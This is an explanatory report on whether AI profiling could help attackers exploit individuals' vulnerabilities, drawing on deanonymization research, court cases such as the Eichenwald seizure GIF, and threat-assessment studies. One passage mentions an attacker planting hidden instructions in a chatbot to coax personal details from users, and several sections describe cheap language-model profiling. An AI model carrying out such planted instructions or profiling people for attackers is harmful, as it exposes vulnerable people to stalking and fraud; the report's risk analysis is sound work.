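# Personalized harm targeting: could AI that profiles people help attackers exploit individual vulnerabilities?

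## What is personalized harm targeting, and what would AI change?

Personalized harm targeting means choosing or shaping an attack on a specific person to exploit that person's vulnerability, which is a medical, psychological or situational fact about them that makes some attack more likely to succeed or more harmful. People did this before computers existed. For example, a swindler might read the death notices and then telephone a widow about her husband's unpaid debts. Mailing the same lottery letter to a million addresses doesn't count, because the letter isn't aimed at any one person's vulnerability. AI programs can now read what a person has written, or what others have written about them, and draw conclusions from it. Whether that makes such attacks easier, cheaper or more common is a question in AI safety, the field that studies how AI systems could cause serious harm and how to prevent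 it.

Researchers in that field would treat the question as a threat model, an account of who might attack, what they want, what they would need, and where someone could stop them. The phrase comes from computer security, whose use of "vulnerability" could cause confusion here. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, defines a vulnerability as a weakness in a system that a malicious actor could exploit. In personalized harm targeting, the weakness is in a person, and engineers cannot patch it.

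### Three kinds of vulnerability

Photosensitive epilepsy is a medical vulnerability. Flashing light can trigger a seizure in someone with the condition, but it just annoys most other people. In 2016, an attacker exploited this difference by sending a flashing image to the journalist Kurt Eichenwald.

Recent bereavement and suicidal thoughts are psychological vulnerabilities. A grieving person may trust a caller they would have hung up on before their loss, and cruelty that most people would shrug off can endanger someone who is thinking about suicide.

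Situational vulnerabilities come from a person's circumstances, such as living alone, hiding from an abuser, or having just lost money to a fraud. People who have just been defrauded badly want their money back, and a second fraudster can exploit this by offering to recover it for a fee.

Situational vulnerability depends heavily on who the attacker is. Someone hiding from an abuser is in danger if the abuser learns their home address, but not if a courier does. In a study of the European Union's law on AI, Galli and Novelli distinguish vulnerability as a trait or state of certain people from vulnerability as a relation, and this example is the second kind.

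Lawmakers have made similar distinctions. US federal courts can increase a sentence when the offender knew, or should have known, that the victim was vulnerable. The U.S. Sentencing Commission (2012) defines such a victim as someone who is unusually vulnerable because of age or physical or mental condition, or "otherwise particularly susceptible to the criminal conduct", which is broad enough to cover both the widow and the fugitive. The EU Artificial Intelligence Act prohibits AI systems that exploit a person's vulnerabilities "due to their age, disability or a specific social or economic situation" when this distorts the person's behaviour and causes significant harm. That wording fits the fraud on the widow better than the flashing image, which causes a seizure rather than influencing a decision.

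The three kinds also leave different traces, so an attacker would have to search for each one differently. Epilepsy lasts for years but may appear only in a medical file or on a patients' forum. A death notice makes a bereavement public, but the worst of the grief may pass within months. A person in hiding tries to leave no trace.

### The five steps of an attack

Five things have to happen before anyone comes to harm in this way.

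1. Somebody forms an intention to harm.
2. The attacker identifies the person. This may mean picking a target, or it may mean deanonymization, which is linking an account under a made-up name to the real person behind it.
3. The attacker learns the vulnerability, either by finding it stated somewhere or by attribute inference: working out a fact that the person never stated from what they wrote, posted or did.
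4. The attacker reaches the person, through a screen, by telephone or on foot.
5. The attacker causes the harm.

If any step fails, the attack fails. Making a step easier does not help an attacker who has already completed it, and much of the disagreement about AI is about this point.

An attacker can start with either the person or the vulnerability. A stalker starts with a person and looks for a way to hurt them, while a fraudster may start with a vulnerability, such as recent widowhood, and look for anyone who has it.

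Security researchers divide the sequence differently. *Beyond Data Privacy* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes social engineering, the psychological manipulation of people into giving up information or access, as investigation, planning, contact and execution. Investigation covers both identifying the target and finding the weak point. During planning, the attacker does the tailoring, which means fitting a message or action to what is known about the target. *Profiling for Pennies* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) starts from a stranger who already has the victim's full name and workplace, and counts the attack as a success once the stranger has a rich and accurate profile. Neither scheme has a separate step for intention. That is reasonable for someone designing a defence, who has to assume an attacker, but an estimate of how many people will actually get hurt has to account for whether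 anyone intends to attack.

Information technology helps most with identifying the person and learning their vulnerability, because both consist of finding and combining information. It also helps an attacker reach someone by email or through an online account. It can find a street address too, but the attacker still has to go there. The last step, harming the person, can be done through a phone or computer if it involves fraud, blackmail, harassment or a flashing image, but a physical assault has to happen in person.

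Technology does not supply an attacker's intention. However, Bengio and colleagues cite studies in which AI products built to hold users' attention reinforced harmful beliefs, so software might strengthen a grudge. Whether a person with a grudge goes on to attack somebody is a question for criminology.

### Language models, agents and scattered text

A language model is a program that estimates which words are likely to come next in a text, or to fill a gap in it. Large language models are trained on enormous amounts of writing and can summarize a document, answer questions about it and reason from it. An AI agent is a language model that can search, use tools and take many steps towards a goal without a person directing each one. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines agents similarly and adds that they can delegate tasks to other agents. A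 language model on its own can only work with its training and the text a user supplies, while an agent can search for more information and use what it finds to choose its next search.

Most of the public information online about an ordinary person is scattered prose, such as a comment under a news story, a club newsletter or an old forum post. Earlier deanonymization methods could do little with it. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) points out that these methods needed either structured data, such as a table of film ratings, or hours of a skilled investigator's time.

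A language model can infer personal details directly from prose, including details the writer never meant to reveal. Chen and colleagues repeat an example from earlier research, a blog post whose writer complains about waiting to make a "hook turn" on the way to work, mentions a clothing size and remembers watching *Twin Peaks* after school. A model can infer from this that the writer is a woman aged 45 to 50 who lives in Melbourne.

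Profiling means gathering information about one person and combining it into a description of them. Its power comes from the combining. Long before language models, Latanya Sweeney showed that a zip code, a birth date and a gender, none of which reveals much alone, were together enough to single out 87% of the US population. An AI agent can keep collecting and comparing such details for as long as somebody pays for the computing.

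### Uplift, and the right comparison

An attacker could already do much of this with effort, so the useful measure is uplift, which is how much more harm an attacker can do with AI than with existing tools.

Organisations use the word "uplift" loosely, and *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists several conflicting senses. The research institute RAND counts any gain in human performance from access to AI. The UK's AI Safety Institute applies the term to bad actors carrying out harmful tasks in the real world. OpenAI rarely uses it, and when it does, it means the change in a model's performance from one version to the next. Uplift figures from different documents may therefore not be comparable.

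Bengio and colleagues define an uplift study as one in which people attempt a task with an AI system and researchers compare the results with a baseline, such as internet access without AI. For personalized harm targeting, the natural baseline is a patient person using a search engine. Without a baseline, researchers would credit AI with finding addresses that a search engine can find in a second.

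Measuring a new model only against last year's AI is no better. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that if each new model is allowed to be slightly worse than the models already out, every release can pass while the total risk keeps rising.

Even with the right baseline, the answer depends on what the researchers count. Lermen and colleagues argue that language models lower the cost of profiling, though they may not notice anything a skilled investigator would miss. A study that gave each participant one target and unlimited time might therefore find almost no uplift, while a study that counted how many people an attacker could profile in a day might find a great deal. Both would measure success at profiling rather than the harm that might result.

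### What the subject leaves out

Bengio and colleagues divide the risks of AI into misuse, malfunctions and systemic risks, which arise from widespread use across society. Personalized harm targeting is misuse because a person sets out to hurt someone else. People often confuse it with three related problems that involve some of the same technology.

Mass persuasion targets a population. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026), a paper on tracing AI agents to the people who run them, distinguishes abuse of individuals (scams, blackmail, the harassment of a former partner) from abuse of collectives, such as disinformation and market manipulation. Evidence about persuasion in one category does not necessarily apply to the other. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, talking with an AI system moved people's beliefs about the answers to trivia questions by 17 percentage points, compared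 with 9 for talking with another human. That average gives little idea of how effectively a stranger could exploit a particular person's vulnerability, such as grief.

Discriminatory automated decisions also rely on profiling, but they are a separate problem. The EU Artificial Intelligence Act restricts social scoring, in which a system rates people by their behaviour or inferred characteristics, and some of them are then treated worse in an unrelated part of life. The people who run such a system may do damage without intending to harm anyone in particular.

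Personalized harm targeting is hardest to distinguish from the harm chatbots do to their own users. Companion products can foster dependence or encourage dangerous acts, and their users may be suicidal or bereaved, which are vulnerabilities an attacker could also exploit. These cases fall outside this report's scope because there is no attacker. Du and colleagues describe a case that does belong here, in which an attacker plants hidden instructions in a chatbot to coax personal details out of its users.

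### Two views of the danger

On the worried view, the newsletter and the forum posts were always public, and ordinary people were safe because piecing such things together was tedious. Lermen and colleagues call this protection "practical obscurity". Investigators could always unmask a particular account, but the work took so long that they saved it for valuable targets. Lermen and colleagues conclude that the protection no longer holds. Du and colleagues add that profiling used to take expertise, which a model now supplies to people who have none. Chen and colleagues put the price of a profile at under three dollars, though their subjects were academics, who leave more public traces than most of us. If this view is right, a woman who wrote about her depression under a made-up name ten years ago was protected by how long it would take to identify her, and it now takes far less time.

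Sceptics argue that cheaper profiling would not help many attackers, because they already know their victims. In a 2016 survey by the Bureau of Justice Statistics, part of the US Department of Justice, 69% of stalking victims knew their stalker. The National Intimate Partner and Sexual Violence Survey's *2016/2017 Report on Stalking* found that, among women who had been stalked at any point in their lives, 43.4% named a current or former partner, 40.6% an acquaintance and 18.7% a stranger. A former husband already knows about his ex-wife's epilepsy, whose death she is mourning and probably where she lives, so he would learn nothing new from a three-dollar AI profile.

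That argument is strong for stalking and weaker elsewhere. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Federal Offenses Involving Vulnerable Victims* covers cases from fiscal year 2023 in which judges applied the vulnerable-victim rule. Strangers were the most common kind of offender (52%), and offenders used deception against 61% of the victims. These figures do not describe crime in general, because they cover only federal convictions, many of them for fraud, and the Commission recorded at most ten victims per case. But they show that strangers exploit vulnerable people in some numbers when they can make money from it. The sceptical argument also does not cover the woman who has fled. The man she fled from may know a lot about her but not where she is, which an AI agent might find.

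A further difficulty is that the stalking surveys predate capable language models, when finding out about a stranger took more work. Strangers may seldom stalk because they seldom have a reason to, or because the effort deterred some who did. A sceptic can fairly reply that search engines had removed much of that effort by 2016. Easier profiling should raise the share of strangers among stalkers if effort was the barrier, but leave it about the same if motive was lacking.

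## Were people attacked through their vulnerabilities before AI?

Offenders exploited other people's vulnerabilities long before capable language models, and some of their cases reached court. In the best-documented cases, the offenders learned what made their victims vulnerable with little effort. Most of them read it on a public page or bought it. This counts against the argument that strangers were kept from attacking by the work of finding such information.

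### The image sent to Kurt Eichenwald

Eichenwald had been open about his epilepsy for decades. He wrote about it in *The New York Times Magazine* in 1987, and in August 2016 he published a *Newsweek* article demanding that the television host Sean Hannity apologize to people with the condition. According to Courthouse News, he has said that information about his health is easy to find online because he speaks publicly on behalf of others with epilepsy.

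He was also a prominent critic of Donald Trump, who was then running for president, and received a great deal of abuse for it. In October 2016, Eichenwald wrote in *Newsweek* that a Twitter user had mentioned his seizures and sent him a video of flashing images, and that he avoided a seizure only by quickly dropping the device. Anyone who read his complaint about this harassment also learned that he had epilepsy and that somebody had already tried to exploit it this way.

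On December 15, 2016, another Twitter user replied to one of Eichenwald's posts with a rapidly flashing image and the words "You deserve a seizure for your posts". The image loaded automatically when Eichenwald opened his notifications. According to his allegations in *Eichenwald v. Rivello* (2018), a ruling by the federal district court in Maryland in the civil suit that followed, he had a severe seizure, and his wife, who saw it, cared for him and called the police. He also alleged that he had another seizure in his sleep, and that a higher dose of medication then left him sedated over the holidays and in need of his family's help with routine tasks. Roberts (2017), in *Jury Says a GIF Is a 'Deadly Weapon' in Twitter Epilepsy Case*, reports that Eichenwald said the first seizure lasted eight minutes.

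Investigators traced the account to John Rayne Rivello, a 29-year-old former marine living in Maryland. The U.S. Department of Justice announced his arrest in March 2017. Its *Maryland Man Arrested for Cyberstalking* quotes messages from his account to other users, including "I know he has epilepsy" and "I hope this sends him into a seizure". His iCloud storage held a screenshot of common seizure triggers from an epilepsy website and a copy of Eichenwald's Wikipedia page, altered to list his date of death as December 16.

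The department gives no date for the list of triggers, so Rivello may have saved it after the attack rather than to prepare for it. Another screenshot in the same storage showed a news story about Eichenwald's efforts to find the sender, so Rivello was still collecting material afterwards. The messages are better evidence that he knew about the epilepsy and wanted to cause a seizure.

Even if he did read the list first, it would have taken him only a few minutes on a public website. The attack itself required a Twitter account and an animated image. Staying anonymous was harder, and Rivello failed. Roberts explains that Rivello used a prepaid SIM card that the phone company could not connect to a name, but he put it in his own iPhone, and the FBI used that to find his Apple account.

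Prosecutors had trouble deciding what crime this was. A Texas grand jury indicted Rivello for aggravated assault with a deadly weapon, and described the weapon as "a Tweet and a Graphic Interchange Format (GIF)", along with an electronic device and his hands. Federal prosecutors charged him separately with cyberstalking but dropped the charge in November 2017 (Curriden, 2017, *Feds Drop Charges Against Ex-Marine in Seizure-Inducing Tweet*). His lawyer argued that the federal offence requires a pattern of messages (ABA Journal, *Federal prosecutors drop charges against man accused of causing a journalist's seizure*). In December 2019 a Dallas County grand jury indicted him again on the state charge, and Raw Story reported that he had apparently agreed to plead guilty to a different offence (2019, *Trump-loving troll who attacked veteran reporter Kurt Eichenwald will plead guilty*). The criminal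 case was still open the following September, when the civil suit ended after Rivello agreed to pay $100,000 (Mealey's, 2020).

The civil suit had by then produced the fullest legal reasoning on this kind of attack. Eichenwald sued in Maryland, but Judge Bredar applied the law of Texas, where the injury happened. Rivello's lawyers asked him to dismiss the battery claim, arguing that battery requires harmful or offensive contact and that there had been no physical contact. Bredar refused. He held that there was contact if, as Eichenwald alleged, light from the screen struck his retina, which turned it into electrical signals that set off the seizure. He noted that other courts had accepted second-hand smoke as battery, and that one in Georgia had accepted a loud noise made over the telephone. He was confident that a Texas court would also find battery if someone deliberately blinded another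 person with a laser.

Bredar was deciding only whether the claim could go ahead, so he assumed that Eichenwald's allegations were true, and because of the payment, no civil trial ever tested them. He wrote that the words on the image had nothing to do with the injury, because the light would have had the same effect on anyone with Eichenwald's condition. The attacker needed to know only that Eichenwald had the condition, and didn't need to tailor the attack to him in any other way.

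### Places where vulnerable people gather

Roberts recalls a 2008 *Wired* report about trolls who put flashing animations on an epilepsy support group's website and triggered seizures among its members. If the same image works on anyone with the condition, an attacker only needs to know where people with it gather, not who they are.

A similar attack took place on Twitter in November 2019, National Epilepsy Awareness Month in the United States. In the first week, attackers posted more than 30 flashing images, using the Epilepsy Foundation's name and hashtags so that its followers would see them. The Identity Theft Resource Center, a US non-profit, says they did not have to break into any account. The foundation's legal advocacy director, quoted in BBC News' *People with epilepsy targeted in Twitter attack*, compared the attack to "a person carrying a strobe light into a convention of people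 with epilepsy".

According to Threatpost, flashing lights or certain patterns can trigger seizures in about 3% of people with epilepsy. Roughly 1% of Americans have epilepsy, so an image shown to a random crowd of Americans would endanger about 3 people in 10,000, compared with 300 in 10,000 if everyone in the crowd had epilepsy. The foundation's followers presumably included relatives and doctors as well as patients, so the true figure was lower than 300, but still far higher than for Twitter as a whole. The attackers chose this audience for its high base rate, which is how common a trait is in a group before anyone infers anything about its members, so they didn't need to profile anyone. Strictly speaking, the attack wasn't personalized harm targeting, because nobody picked out a specific person.

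How much damage the strobing images did is unknown. Gizmodo's *Trolls Sent Strobing GIFS to People With Epilepsy in A Targeted Attack* could not establish how many people saw them, and Digital Trends' *Malicious attacker targeted epilepsy group on Twitter in bid to cause seizures* could not establish whether anyone was hurt. The foundation filed a criminal complaint with federal and state prosecutors in Maryland but did not publicly name the users. Britain has since made it a specific offence to send such images to people with epilepsy.

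William Melchert-Dinkel, a nurse in Minnesota, also went where vulnerable people gathered, but he manipulated them one at a time. According to the Minnesota Supreme Court in *State v. Melchert-Dinkel* (2014), he looked for suicidal people in online forums, posed as a suicidal young female nurse, won their trust and encouraged them to kill themselves. He made false suicide pacts with some of them. He told police that he had made about ten such pacts and believed that about five of the people had killed themselves. Prosecutors charged him over the deaths of Mark Drybrough, a 32-year-old man in England, in 2005, and Nadia Kajouji, an 18-year-old student in Canada, in 2008.

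People came to these forums to tell strangers that they were suicidal, so Melchert-Dinkel did not have to infer anyone's state of mind. The difficult part for him may have been keeping up a false identity and feigning sympathy through long private conversations, which took a lot of time for each victim.

A trial judge convicted him in 2011 under a state law against advising, encouraging or assisting a suicide. The Minnesota Supreme Court reversed the convictions three years later. It held that the bans on "advising" and "encouraging" violated constitutional free speech protections, but it left the ban on assisting in place. The judge then convicted him again, of assisting Drybrough's suicide and attempting to assist Kajouji's, and sentenced him to 178 days in jail. An appeals court later overturned the Kajouji conviction.

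A psychological vulnerability can be as dangerous as a medical one, but the courts found it easier to deal with the attack on Eichenwald's medical vulnerability than with Melchert-Dinkel's attacks on psychological ones. Bredar could treat the flashing image as a blow because it worked regardless of what Eichenwald thought about it. Melchert-Dinkel's messages worked only through what his victims thought and felt, and much of what he wrote to them turned out to be protected speech.

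### Vulnerabilities for sale

Fraudsters could buy lists of vulnerable people. In January 2021, the US Justice Department announced that Epsilon Data Management, a large marketing company in Texas, would pay $150 million to resolve a criminal charge of conspiracy to commit mail and wire fraud. Between 2008 and 2017, employees in one of its units had sold data on more than 30 million consumers to clients running frauds by post. The clients sent fake prize notices and astrology letters falsely presented as personal, and many of the people who paid were elderly. Most of the settlement, $127.5 million, was to compensate victims. Later in 2021, another marketing-data company, KBM Group, reached a $42 million settlement over similar sales. In 2024, a federal jury convicted two former Epsilon employees.

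The fraudsters needed no skill at profiling because they had hired Epsilon, which had records of what households bought and which mailings they answered. Epsilon used statistical models to predict who would respond to a given client's letters. No one had to know that a particular man was lonely or beginning to lose his memory. If he had sent money for one fake prize, he was a good prospect for the next. Epsilon was inferring people's susceptibility on a very large scale, years before language models could infer personal attributes from prose.

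The case barely meets the definition. The letters were mass-produced, and only the choice of recipients depended on anything about them as individuals. But choosing people for their susceptibility is enough to qualify, and it let a client spend its postage on the people it was most likely to hurt.

Brokers also sold information about individuals. Liam Youens had been obsessed with Amy Boyer since they were at school in New Hampshire. In 1999 he paid Docusearch, a company that sold personal information over the internet, $45 for her Social Security number and $109 for the address of her workplace, according to the New Hampshire Supreme Court's opinion in *Remsburg v. Docusearch* (2003). Docusearch got the address through a subcontractor, who telephoned Boyer and lied about who was calling and why. That October, Youens drove to her workplace, fatally shot Boyer, who was 20, as she was leaving,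 and then killed himself.

Boyer's vulnerability was situational, because on working days she would be at a particular place and leave it at a particular time. Youens had been fixated on her for years without having that information, which suggests that an attacker who knows the victim can still have something to learn. This is also the only case here in which finding the vulnerability clearly took skill. The subcontractor had that skill, and Youens bought the resulting information for $109.

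With Youens dead, Boyer's mother sued the broker, Docusearch. The New Hampshire court held that anyone who sells information about a person has a duty to take reasonable care, because stalking and identity theft are foreseeable results. It also held that a work address is not private if members of the public can see the person going to work. In effect, the court recognized that information can be dangerous in the hands of someone who buys it even if passersby could have seen it for themselves. The two sides settled in 2004 for $85,000.

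### The eBay employees

The people who harassed Ina and David Steiner had far greater resources than Youens or Rivello. The Steiners publish EcommerceBytes, a newsletter about online selling, from Natick, Massachusetts. In 2019 a group of eBay employees, several of whom worked in corporate security and intelligence, became angry about the newsletter's coverage of the company. They sent the couple death threats and anonymous deliveries, and some travelled to Natick to watch them. *eBays agreed to pay nearly $50 million to couple sent cockroaches* (Willingham, 2026) lists live insects, a funeral wreath and a bloody pig mask among the deliveries.

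The employees used the couple's home address and the fact that two people who publish a newsletter have little protection against a company that size. They do not seem to have exploited any illness or private grief. They did some tailoring, such as sending a book about surviving the death of a spouse, which is a threat only if the recipient is married. But they could have learned from the newsletter itself that the Steiners were married. The campaign did take organization, including a plan for eBay staff to offer the couple help with the harassment their colleagues were carrying out.

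Federal prosecutors charged seven former eBay employees in 2020. VCPost's *eBay Case Closed After Settlement in Shocking Harassment Campaign* (2026) reported that most pleaded guilty and received prison sentences or home confinement. James Baugh, a former senior director of security, received the longest sentence, 57 months. WBUR (2024) reported that eBay agreed to pay $3 million, the maximum fine for the six stalking and witness tampering offences it was charged with, and to accept an outside monitor for three years.

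The Steiners' lawsuit took longer. The parties announced a settlement in February 2026, failed to complete it, and reached a new one in July for $55.7 million. The couple receive $48.7 million and charities get the rest (Insurance Journal, *eBay Settles Couple's Harassment, Stalking Claims for $55.7 Million*, 2026). eBay said that what its employees did was "wrong, reprehensible and should never have happened". In November, one of eBay's insurers sued to avoid covering the settlement, arguing that eBay had settled without the insurer's consent (Morton, *Insurer Sues eBay, Ex-Execs Over $55.7M Cyberstalking Settlement*, 2026).

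### How the offenders found out

| Case | Vulnerability | How the offender learned it |
|---|---|---|
| Eichenwald, 2016 | Epilepsy | The victim had written about it |
| Epilepsy Foundation, 2019 | Epilepsy, in some of the audience | Assumed it from where the audience gathered |
| Melchert-Dinkel, 2005–2008 | Suicidal thoughts | The victims said so in forums |
| Epsilon's clients, 2008–2017 | Susceptibility to postal fraud | Bought lists |
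| Boyer, 1999 | A predictable place and time | Bought the address from a broker |
| The Steiners, 2019 | A home address and little protection | Easy for a corporate security team to find |

None of these offenders spent weeks piecing a profile together from scattered posts, a task that language models now make much easier. An AI agent would not have helped Rivello learn of Eichenwald's vulnerability, because Eichenwald had announced it in a national magazine. The 2019 attackers skipped that step. If Boyer's workplace had been mentioned online, an agent might have found it and saved Youens $109 and a wait of some weeks. Epsilon's clients depended on purchase records that are not on the open web, so a model reading public text would not have replaced what they bought.

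These cases partly support the sceptics. Attackers with a motive found what they needed using the tools of their time, and in most of them something else limited the harm, such as the hours Melchert-Dinkel had to spend on each conversation.

Someone who takes the worried view can accept all of that and draw the opposite conclusion. If vulnerabilities used to be hard to discover, attackers would have targeted people whose vulnerabilities were easy to discover, and those are the people in the table. Surely other journalists in 2016 had both a medical condition and a crowd of furious readers, but had told nobody outside their families about the condition. An attacker like Rivello, who relied on public information, could not have used it against them. On this reading, the cases show only which victims attackers could reach, and easier profiling would expose more people.

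The cases cannot settle this, because both explanations predict the same table. Evidence about would-be attackers who looked for a victim's weakness and gave up would help, but such people rarely come to the attention of a court.

The table also has almost no offenders who knew their victims personally. Youens had been at school with Boyer, but none of the offenders learned of a vulnerability by living with the victim or caring for them. The stalking surveys, however, find that most victims know their stalker. Cases like these are probably missing because they rarely become famous. When a man frightens his former wife by using what he knows about her panic attacks, she may not report it, and if she does, the police may record it as harassment or domestic abuse. A national newspaper is unlikely to cover it, and it would be hard to find by searching court records for attacks on vulnerable people.

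### Attacks that never reached a court

Some of these offenders nearly escaped notice. The deaths that Melchert-Dinkel encouraged looked like suicides involving nobody else, and the police took an interest only after Celia Blay, a retired teacher in England, had traced him largely on her own. He estimated that about five people had died, but prosecutors charged him over two deaths. Epsilon's employees sold data to fraudsters for nine years. People who lose money to a fake prize may be too embarrassed to tell anyone, or may never realize it was a fraud.

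Prosecutors also need an offence that fits the attack. The cyberstalking charge against Rivello was dropped, and most of what Melchert-Dinkel wrote was lawful in Minnesota after the state's supreme court struck down part of the statute. If an attack does serious harm but matches no crime, there is no conviction to study.

For these reasons the cases cannot show how common such attacks were, whether they were increasing, or how often the attacker was a stranger. They do establish that people carried out such attacks without AI and that the attacks could kill. The sample of victims is also skewed, since three were journalists, who have an audience, know how to document what happens to them, and can interest other reporters in the story.

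The cases may also understate how much research attackers did to learn their victims' vulnerabilities. Rivello made a careless mistake with his phone, and Youens put his plans on a website before he carried them out. An attacker who patiently researches a victim's medical history is likely to be just as patient in covering his tracks. If so, courts would mostly have seen the careless attackers.

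## What does threat-assessment research say about who attacks and what stops them?

Threat assessment is the practice of judging whether someone who has raised concern may attack a target, and managing that risk. The US Secret Service pioneered it to protect presidents, and police and clinicians now use similar methods for stalking and domestic violence. Court records mostly cover attackers whom the police caught, but threat assessors also deal with people who frighten others and never attack anyone, so researchers can compare them with people who do attack. This research gives some idea of what attackers find out about a target beforehand, and which attackers already have that information.

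### Attacks on public figures

The field's founding study was the Secret Service's Exceptional Case Study Project. It covered all 83 people known to have attacked, or come close to attacking, a prominent public figure in the United States between 1949 and 1996. The researchers gathered court, mental health and other records on each of them and interviewed 24.

*Protective Intelligence and Threat Assessment Investigations* (Fein and Vossekuil, 1998), a guide for police based on the project, reports that none of the 43 people who carried out an attack had directly threatened the target first. Fewer than a tenth of all 83 had threatened either the target or a law enforcement agency. But two thirds had said or written something suggesting they were considering an attack, often to relatives or friends or in a diary.

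Many of them had more than one target in mind. Some who wanted fame considered governors and members of Congress, then settled on the president or vice president because that would attract more attention. Their final choice often depended on who was within reach or who they believed was too well protected. They did not always choose someone they disliked. One man said he would have voted for the politician he was accused of trying to kill.

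Attackers like these choose targets partly based on information about access. Easier profiling would let them compare more people and pick the least protected, which means selecting a target by situational vulnerability.

Meloy and Amman (2016) extended the evidence by 20 years in *Public Figure Attacks in the United States, 1995–2015*, using mainly news reports of 56 attacks. Of the 39 offenders whose earlier behaviour they could establish, two had directly threatened the target. Only one attacker seemed to want fame. The most common known motives were anger at a court or another part of government (23%) and retaliation for something specific (21%).

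Just over half of the attacks took place at the victim's home or workplace. Meloy and Amman conclude that attackers may not need long surveillance when a public figure's movements are predictable. These attackers needed to know where and when to find the victim. In the 57% of attacks that were shootings, the attacker didn't need to know about the victim's health.

### From grievance to attack

Fein and Vossekuil found that almost none of the attacks were impulsive. The idea grew over weeks, months or years. More than half of the 83 people had gone through a major upheaval in the year before, such as losing a job or a relationship.

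Threat assessors describe this development as a pathway. Sundermier's training slides, *Warning Behaviors* (2016), list its stages as grievance (the person believes that somebody has wronged them), ideation (they start to see violence as an answer), research and planning (they find out about the target), preparation, breach (they get past whatever protects the target) and attack. According to Fein and Vossekuil, the overwhelming majority of cases that police hear about do not end in an attack.

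This report refers to grievance and ideation together as forming an intention. Profiling is part of research and planning, so it helps only people who have already begun to think about violence. The longer that research takes, the more time relatives and colleagues may have to notice it and tell someone. Meloy and Amman suggest that a predictable target may shorten the time between deciding to attack and attacking. If an AI agent could work out a private person's routine in an hour, assessors might lose some of the time they now have to intervene.

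Meloy, Hoffmann and colleagues (2012) proposed eight warning behaviours for recognizing people who are moving along the pathway. *Warning Behaviors of Explicit Threateners* (Almond, Zamany and colleagues, 2026) tested these behaviours on 257 people, recruited online, who said they had made an explicit threat of violence between 2015 and 2020. Of these, 133 said they had gone on to commit or attempt violence, which could be anything from a shove to a killing.

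| Warning behaviour | What it means | Violent group | Non-violent group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pathway behaviour | Research, planning or preparation | 68% | 19% |
| Fixation | Intense preoccupation with a person or cause | 67% | 31% |
| Identification | Seeing oneself as a warrior or like earlier attackers | 62% | 16% |
| Novel aggression | A first act of violence, as a test | 62% | 15% |
| Energy burst | A sudden increase in activity related to the target | 65% | 17% |
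| Leakage | Telling a third party about the intention | 61% | 14% |
| Last resort | Desperation that seems to leave only violence | 61% | 19% |
| Direct threat | Threatening the target | 83% | 73% |

Among people who did nothing violent, fixation was fairly common, but research and preparation were much rarer. When Almond and colleagues analysed the behaviours together, pathway behaviour, an energy burst and novel aggression predicted violence best, each multiplying the odds by roughly three or four. Direct threats hardly distinguished violent people from the rest, partly because everyone in the sample had threatened somebody.

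The exact percentages may be unreliable. Participants described their own past behaviour when they already knew whether they had become violent. Twenty-four of the 257 reported a homicide or attempted homicide, which seems high for online survey workers who were mostly married and had degrees. Some may have invented their answers, although the researchers had already excluded 88 people who answered a repeated question inconsistently.

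Studies of known attackers found similar results but disagree on some behaviours. Almond and colleagues cite comparisons in which terrorists and school shooters showed more pathway behaviour than other people of concern. But energy bursts and novel aggression were associated with violence in one study of extremists and with its absence in another.

Even if the percentages are right, a single behaviour would be a poor warning sign. Suppose that 20 out of every 1,000 people reported to the police would go on to attack. At the rates in the table, about 14 of those 20 would have done research or made preparations, but so would about 180 of the other 980. Precision, the share of people showing the behaviour who are violent, would be about 7%. In the survey it was 80%, because more than half of the participants had been violent.

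Direct threats also warrant attention, even though most assassins never made one. In five studies collected in the National Academies' *Threatening Communications and Behavior* (2011), between 21% and 41% of people who directly threatened a public figure later approached that person.

### Who stalks, and who becomes violent

Most victims of personalized harm targeting are not famous, so research on stalking is more relevant. In *Stalking*, an overview of that research, Weekes and Storey (2025) describe the typology by the psychiatrist Paul Mullen and his colleagues as the most commonly used. It sorts stalkers into five types.

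- Rejected stalkers have lost a close relationship, usually with a partner, and want reconciliation, revenge or both.
- Intimacy seekers are lonely and imagine a loving relationship with a stranger or acquaintance.
- Incompetent suitors make crude and insistent advances, also to strangers or acquaintances.
- Resentful stalkers want revenge on someone they blame for an injustice or humiliation.
- Predatory stalkers gather information about a stranger, usually a woman or child, in preparation for a sexual attack.

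Mullen's team based the types on 145 people seen at a forensic psychiatry clinic because of their stalking. According to the abstract of *Study of stalkers* (1999), 30% of the victims were former partners, 23% knew the stalker through the victim's or stalker's professional work, 11% were other contacts from work, and 14% were strangers.

Partners and former partners make up a larger share in other counts, including the US survey cited earlier. The Independent reports that a former partner was responsible in 74% of cases at the Hampshire Stalking Partnership in England, whose psychologists work with offenders. A clinic that treats delusional patients will see many intimacy seekers, while a service that works with the police will probably see more men who will not leave an ex-wife alone. Strangers are a minority in all three counts.

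Former partners are also the most dangerous group. Weekes and Storey cite a survey of stalking victims in which 45% of those stalked by a former partner had been physically assaulted, compared with 14% of those with some other relationship to the stalker. Former partners were the most likely to try to kill the victim and to violate a protection order. The overall rate of violence is less certain. *Stalking and Violence* (Meloy, 2002) compares ten groups of stalkers, and most of the rates fall between 21% and 48%, but one group in Los Angeles reached 76%.

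Stalkers give more warning than assassins do. The American Academy of Psychiatry and the Law reports that in Mullen's sample, 73% of stalkers who committed assault had made threats first. Resentful stalkers threatened most often (87%), followed by rejected ones (71%). Clinicians disagree about how often resentful stalkers act on their threats. Weekes and Storey consider them likely to be violent, while other clinical guidance ranks them least likely to commit assault. Intimacy seekers seldom become violent, because they can see that violence would not win them a relationship.

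### The victim's circumstances in risk tools

Assessors use structured tools to avoid relying on instinct, and several cover the victim as well as the offender. The Guidelines for Stalking Assessment and Management, or SAM, list 30 risk factors, grouped under the stalking itself, the perpetrator, and the victim's vulnerability. Weekes and Storey describe the victim vulnerability factors as barriers that could stop victims from protecting themselves. The assessor rates each factor and imagines how the case might develop, then judges the risk of continued stalking and of serious physical harm as low, moderate or high.

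The Stalking Risk Profile has 40 factors, including the victim's psychological and social vulnerabilities, and the assessor uses a different set for each of Mullen's types. Jacquelyn Campbell, a nursing researcher, designed the Danger Assessment to estimate the risk that an abusive partner will kill. The victim answers 20 yes-or-no questions. Most are about the abuser, but some are about her own situation, such as whether she has recently left him or has a child who is not his.

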